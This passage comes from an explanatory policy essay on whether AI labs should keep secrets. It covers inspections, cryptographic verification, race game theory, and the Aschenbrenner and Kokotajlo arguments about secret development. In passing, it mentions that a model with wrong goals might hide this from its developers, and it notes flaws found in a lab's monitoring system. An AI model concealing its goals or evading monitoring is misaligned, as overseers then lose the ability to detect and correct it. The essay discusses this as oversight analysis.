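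But bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank can't choose them, set their questions or send them home, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR's team is also much smaller. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and added that big banks get whole teams of examiners with long-established methods. He still preferred six to none. A bank's secrets are also mostly about its customers, and would help a competitor much less than a new training method would.

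The public learns little from bank supervision. Examiners' findings are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, and its depositors had no way to see them. An AI regulator that received every secret and published nothing could leave the public just as uninformed, so it would need a duty to publish at least its conclusions.

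### Inspecting on site, and proving without showing

Keeping an inspection on the company's premises protects its files well. OpenAI's pilot did this, so a thief who later broke into METR wouldn't have found the code. But inspectors can still remember what they saw. If they work on the company's machines, the company can also see which documents they open, and perhaps guess which employee told them where to look. That is a good reason to let inspectors interview staff privately.

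Cryptography can prove some things about data without revealing it. The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Alder could publish the fingerprint of its full June report alongside the redacted version. If the attorney general demanded the full report two years later, Alder would have to produce a file with the same fingerprint, so it couldn't secretly rewrite the sentence about managers keeping the model running.

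If Alder published a fingerprint of a short fact alone, such as the figure "70%", anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all 101 whole percentages and find the match in under a second. Alder could prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before taking the fingerprint.

A company could also run tests inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that hides data even from the machine's owner. Alder would load its encrypted weights, the evaluator would load its secret questions, and only the score would come out, so the evaluator couldn't copy the model and Alder couldn't train on the questions. But this protection depends on the hardware being secure. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD server chips. The attacker needs physical access to the server,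 which Alder would have if the test ran in its own data centre.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that problem because they rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. They let one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers that went into it. Alder could prove that the model with a certain published fingerprint gave a certain answer, while keeping the weights secret. But these proofs are slow to produce. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed one input correctly. At that speed, proving the results of a 1,000-question test would take more than ten days, and GPT-3, released in 2020, was 13 times larger than that model. Newer systems are probably faster, but a full safety evaluation can involve millions of calculations.

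All of these methods prove something only about a file or program that the company chooses to submit. They can't show whether Alder tested a tamer version of its model or kept a second log. Somebody would still have to go into the building and talk to the engineers to find out what the company hadn't submitted.

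## Does secrecy make an AI race safer or more dangerous?

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic's competitors could read the report. Rivals can also learn something about how close they are to each other from inspections, incident reports and published test results. A company that learns it is slightly behind might cut its safety testing to catch up, but so might a company that knows nothing about its rivals and imagines they are far ahead. Researchers have used game theory to work out when each danger is greater.

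### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

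A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI works, and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 minus a number called enmity, which ranges from 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others are doing.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

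- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Both choose full safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%, but it would add a 1% risk of disaster to the half of races the team was going to win anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with 1.5 chooses 0.75 and scores 0.75. Its rival's score could be anything from 0 to 1, so it wins 75% of the time. Cutting safety by 0.01 would again gain it as much as it lost.
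- **Both teams know both capabilities.** Suppose they are 1.5 and 1.3. If the leader chose 0.75, the other team could choose slightly less than 0.55, win, and have a 55% chance of success. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until the rival has none left to give up. That happens when the leader's safety level is 0.2, the gap between them, and the chance of disaster is then 80%.

If the weaker team's capability were 0.5 instead of 1.3, the leader could take every precaution and still be safe from being overtaken.

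| What the teams know | Disaster risk, 1.5 against 1.3 | Disaster risk, 1.5 against 0.5 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

Knowing each other's capability makes these two teams more dangerous on average because it frightens close rivals more than it reassures distant ones. But the result depends on the numbers. If the maximum capability is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both. With five teams and the original numbers, the risk is 60% if they know nothing and about 67% whether they know only their own capability or everyone's, so information hardly matters. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity and merging teams, which probably has more effect than controlling what teams know.

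### When luck matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, and uses a number called decisiveness to set how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 60% of the time if decisiveness is 2, 77% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 10.

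In the main example from one model of an AI race, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous above it. Decisiveness is low when luck matters a lot in who wins. Cutting corners then gains a team little, so even close rivals who can see each other's capabilities stay fairly careful. Public knowledge also lets weak teams see that they are weak, which gives them less reason to gamble.

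Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with races between countries. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 American officials learned that the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. If the Soviet Union had revealed how few missiles it had, there might have been no race.

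The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 had the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had been in no hurry to launch an American satellite, but once everyone could see that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, the United States launched one within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and a lie caused the missile race as much as secrecy did.

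### Which assumptions decide the result

The answer depends largely on whether a small lead in AI is decisive. If a company can use its best model to build a better one, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody can catch up. If customers buy whichever product is best this month, a small lead only brings in some extra revenue. The companies' beliefs about this matter as much as the truth, because they determine how much risk the companies take. For this reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that unfounded hype about rapid AI progress could be dangerous. Claims of rapid progress now look much better founded, which in their model strengthens the case for keeping capabilities private.

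But AI companies can't hide much about their capabilities, because they sell their models and anybody can test them. The public can already see that the leading companies are close in capability, which is the most dangerous situation in both models of the race. Secrecy can hide only the AI models that a company hasn't released, and rumours about those might frighten competitors as much as Khrushchev's boasts frightened the United States.

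The models also assume that a team which knows it is far behind will stop taking risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested something similar by having people play a game in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players also responded to their opponent's last move, so one player's carelessness could spread to the other. The result comes from a game, but it gives some reason to doubt that telling a company it is losing will make it more careful.

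Teams in these models know exactly how much risk they are taking, but real developers don't, and they may need outsiders to tell them. Secrecy can therefore add a danger that neither model includes.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also can't make agreements, though a footnote accepts that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can see each other's progress. They race when the danger is low, but when it is moderate, it is stable either for both to race or for both to hold back. A firm that couldn't see its rival's progress would find it much harder to hold back, because it wouldn't know whether the rival was doing so too. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard stays out of a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. That would also be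 difficult if each side hid what it was doing.

These models do not include theft. In the two-team example, a theft that raised the weaker team's capability from 0.5 to 1.3 would increase the risk from zero to 80% if both teams knew about it. This is close to the main argument for better security.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, made that argument the same year in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He expects a dangerous period when AI becomes able to improve itself. He thinks that if American companies are one to two years ahead of China at that point, they could spend, say, an extra six months making sure their AI is safe, but that if they are only one to two months ahead, they will have to race.

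He thinks methods need protecting earlier than weights. Stealing GPT-4 wouldn't have helped China much. Stealing a model that could do AI research would let China automate its own research at once, even if it had been a long way behind. But companies discover the methods for building such a model years before they build it, so he wanted them to protect their methods immediately. He estimated that these methods could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power.

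He also thinks companies can keep their secrets. Traders have told him that an hour's conversation could give away their firm's whole advantage, yet these firms stay ahead. He thinks only dozens of people at an AI company need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms can keep secrets more easily, though, because many of them hold departing employees to long non-competes, which are void in California.

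Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that without leaks they would be years ahead. More than two years later, the best Chinese open-weight models are three to seven months behind, depending on the test. Leaks could explain this, but Chinese companies could also have found the methods themselves, read them in published papers or distilled American models. In that case, better security would give American companies a much shorter lead than he hoped for. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

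A few extra months could still be valuable if the leader used them for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when companies develop AI twice as fast, they have half as long to use each generation of models for safety research before the next one replaces it. A company that protects its secrets but races anyway may lose the extra time that secrecy gave it.

A large lead may not make an AI race safer when the competitors are bitter enemies. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a bigger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that what a laggard does with a risky technology depends on how hostile the competitors are. A government that expects defeat might use an AI it doesn't trust because it has little to lose.

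### The graphite secret

Aschenbrenner's historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow down neutrons well enough for a nuclear reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard asked him to keep the result secret from Germany. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded from his measurements that graphite wouldn't work. German scientists used heavy water instead and never had enough of it.

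Aschenbrenner says this doomed the German bomb project. That is probably too strong, since Germany spent far less on a bomb than the United States did, and some historians think the German army also rejected graphite because of its cost. But it is a good example of how much a small secret can matter.

Secrecy can also keep people inside a project from finding their own mistakes. If Bothe had been able to compare his measurement with Fermi's, he would have known that something was wrong.

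### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, worries that an AI company will make a mistake like Bothe's about whether its most powerful system is safe. He made this argument in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task.

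He guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it, and expects them to hide AGI for longer because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and being shut down. AI would be doing much of the research, so they would need fewer people and could keep the secret more easily. That would leave a few dozen people to decide whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of their concerns mattered.

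Kokotajlo compares AI development with building rockets. SpaceX's engineers understand the physics and run detailed simulations, yet their rockets have still blown up. AI developers have no equally good theory of how training produces a model's goals. A rocket explosion is also obvious, whereas a model with the wrong goals might try to hide the problem from its developers.

Outsiders find problems that insiders miss. Two visiting researchers found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks. Kokotajlo wants thousands of people looking for such problems.

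Kokotajlo also objects that even if the AI did what its makers wanted, a tiny group would control something that might help them take over a government. He expects company leaders to tell the president, partly because a president who already shares the secret is likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor. He doesn't think it is enough for good people to build such an AI first, because they would be tempted too. They might, for example, use it to avoid being put on trial for risks they had taken.

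He used to think openness was dangerous because it would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening through its spies. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding, but Stalin still found out about it.

This argument is convincing about China but less so about other American companies, which don't have intelligence services and could learn from an announcement that a method works and is worth copying. Kokotajlo's evidence that China already knows the companies' secrets is also thin. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he says security experts at leading companies have told him that Chinese spies have probably already got in, but security staff ought to assume this whether or not it is true.

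He doesn't want companies to publish everything. He would keep weights away from terrorists, but once a company's models reached an agreed score, it would have to:

- publish the best results of its internal models
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it uses internally
- publish a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that its AI isn't endangering people, and invite comments on it
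- let its staff criticise the safety case in public without asking permission

### A government project

Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could protect its weights if stealing them were China's top priority. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would undergo extreme vetting and move to a secure site, where they would be constantly monitored and have less freedom to leave. Their companies might become contractors, as Boeing is for military aircraft. Civilian uses would come later, just as Boeing went from bombers to passenger jets.

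His other reason is that he doesn't want chief executives to control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Governments have courts, laws and centuries of practice at controlling armies. He admits that a government project might be incompetent, but thinks the alternative is worse.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and that the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. The leading American models still come from private companies.

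The usual precedent for making AI research secret by law is the Atomic Energy Act. Normally, information is secret only after an official classifies it. Under the Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is what lawyers call "born secret": it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document.

Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes a 1979 case in which the government sued *The Progressive* over an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist, Howard Morland, had written it using interviews and public information. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

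Zhang and Henderson think that the Act may already apply to an AI model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb, and to the weights of an open model if people can get the explanation out of them. The Act doesn't cover ordinary training methods, and a new law that did would be much stricter than trade-secret law. Cedar did nothing illegal when it independently found Alder's training recipe and published it. Under a born-secret rule, Cedar's researchers could go to prison for publishing the recipe if they had reason to believe that doing so would harm the United States.

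American courts might not let the government stop people from publishing AI research. According to Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, such a rule is presumed unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They support classifying dangerous AI research, but they think this would require a new law from Congress, which could be hard to defend in court. They also think the Constitution probably protects algorithms but not weights. Staff on a government project would be easier to restrict, because they would sign an agreement like the one Frank Snepp signed with the CIA.

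An article in The National Interest (2025) draws a different lesson from the same Act. It praises Congress's 1954 revision for creating clear central rules that encouraged commercial development.

### What a government project would cost

Many of the people who build American AI are foreign, and most foreigners can't get a US security clearance. The Manhattan Project had the same problem. In 1940 the US Army advised against letting Fermi or Szilard do secret work, although Szilard was the main campaigner for secrecy in American physics. Klaus Fuchs, whom the British had cleared, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

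Excluding people who know secrets can also spread those secrets. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, lost his clearance in 1950 because officials suspected he was a communist. The United States let him go to China five years later, and he led its missile programme. If the government took over an AI company and forced out a third of its researchers, some would probably join foreign competitors.

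The effects on science would depend on how far classification went. When the wartime government hid inventions, other inventors lost years of follow-on work, though contractors who could share secrets with each other did better. A project with many cleared companies might therefore keep making progress, but it would exclude university researchers, including most of those who study AI safety independently.

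A classified project would also be hard to control democratically. Aschenbrenner is right that nobody elected the chief executives, but Gibbons points out that a US president can order a nuclear attack alone, so the nuclear example doesn't show that governments always share such power. The checks Aschenbrenner relies on work only if judges, legislators and voters know what is happening. In a classified project, Alder's engineer could take her warning to an inspector general or certain committees of Congress, but probably not to the California attorney general. METR would need clearances to inspect anything.

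*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes public debate harder. The public could therefore have less information just when the most important decisions are being made.

### Secret tests for private models

The US government has already made part of its AI oversight secret without taking over any company. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) set up classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. Their developers can volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order doesn't create a licensing system.

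In August the White House said it had finished the detailed framework but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, defends some of this secrecy. The columnist thinks the main purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

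A government can have good reason to keep its test questions secret and still publish its rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that the government used to publish how strong encryption had to be before export controls applied, while keeping its own methods of assessment classified. She wants similar public thresholds for AI, a time limit after which a company may release its model, a right of appeal and yearly statistics. She also reports that the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's newest models for 19 days during the summer. Customers had no warning and no published rules to consult. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as part of a shift in which decisions about who can use AI move out of open politics.

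### Do the two arguments conflict?

Most of what Aschenbrenner wants to hide is different from what Kokotajlo wants to reveal. Aschenbrenner is worried about weights and training methods, while Kokotajlo wants people to know what the models can do, what could go wrong and how the company is dealing with it. A company could guard its weights and methods closely and still publish its test results, safety case and incident reports.

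Some policy proposals already combine transparency with competition against China. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for more transparency about AI that does AI research and for extending America's lead over China. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, wants companies to disclose their most capable models even while only their own staff can use them, because it worries that government testing misses these models.

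The division between methods and capabilities doesn't always work, though. According to the game-theory models, close rivals shouldn't know each other's capabilities. If Alder announced that its unreleased model could do a month of research in a day, Birch might skip its safety tests to catch up. To avoid this, Alder could tell a regulator at once and the public later, or say only that the model had passed an agreed threshold. But a long delay would defeat the purpose of telling the public. If Alder builds a new model every three months and waits three months to report on each one, the public will always be discussing a model that Alder has already replaced.

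Giving outsiders access to the models also creates a risk of distillation. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused made about 16 million exchanges with its models. Most of Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would be honest. If 50 of them were working for a competitor, each would need 320,000 exchanges to reach that total, which the company should notice. If all 10,000 took part, each would need only 1,600, which would look like ordinary work. Vetting the researchers and limiting how much they can use the models would remove most of this risk.

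A safety case is harder to separate from a company's methods. If Alder says its model is safe because of how it was trained, readers can't judge the claim without knowing about the training. Alder could show the details to an outside evaluator, but then only a few people could look for mistakes. That is better than no outside review, but much less than Kokotajlo wants.

The two arguments conflict most over a government project. Aschenbrenner wants researchers in secure buildings with clearances, and such a project would probably hide its capabilities and accidents along with its methods. It could instead follow De Mooy's rule for the government's tests, which lets officials classify particular technical findings but not the fact that a review took place, how long it lasted or what it decided. The project would then report what its AI could do and whether it had passed its safety tests. Congress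 would have to require these reports in the law creating the project, because the people running it would have strong reasons not to publish them.
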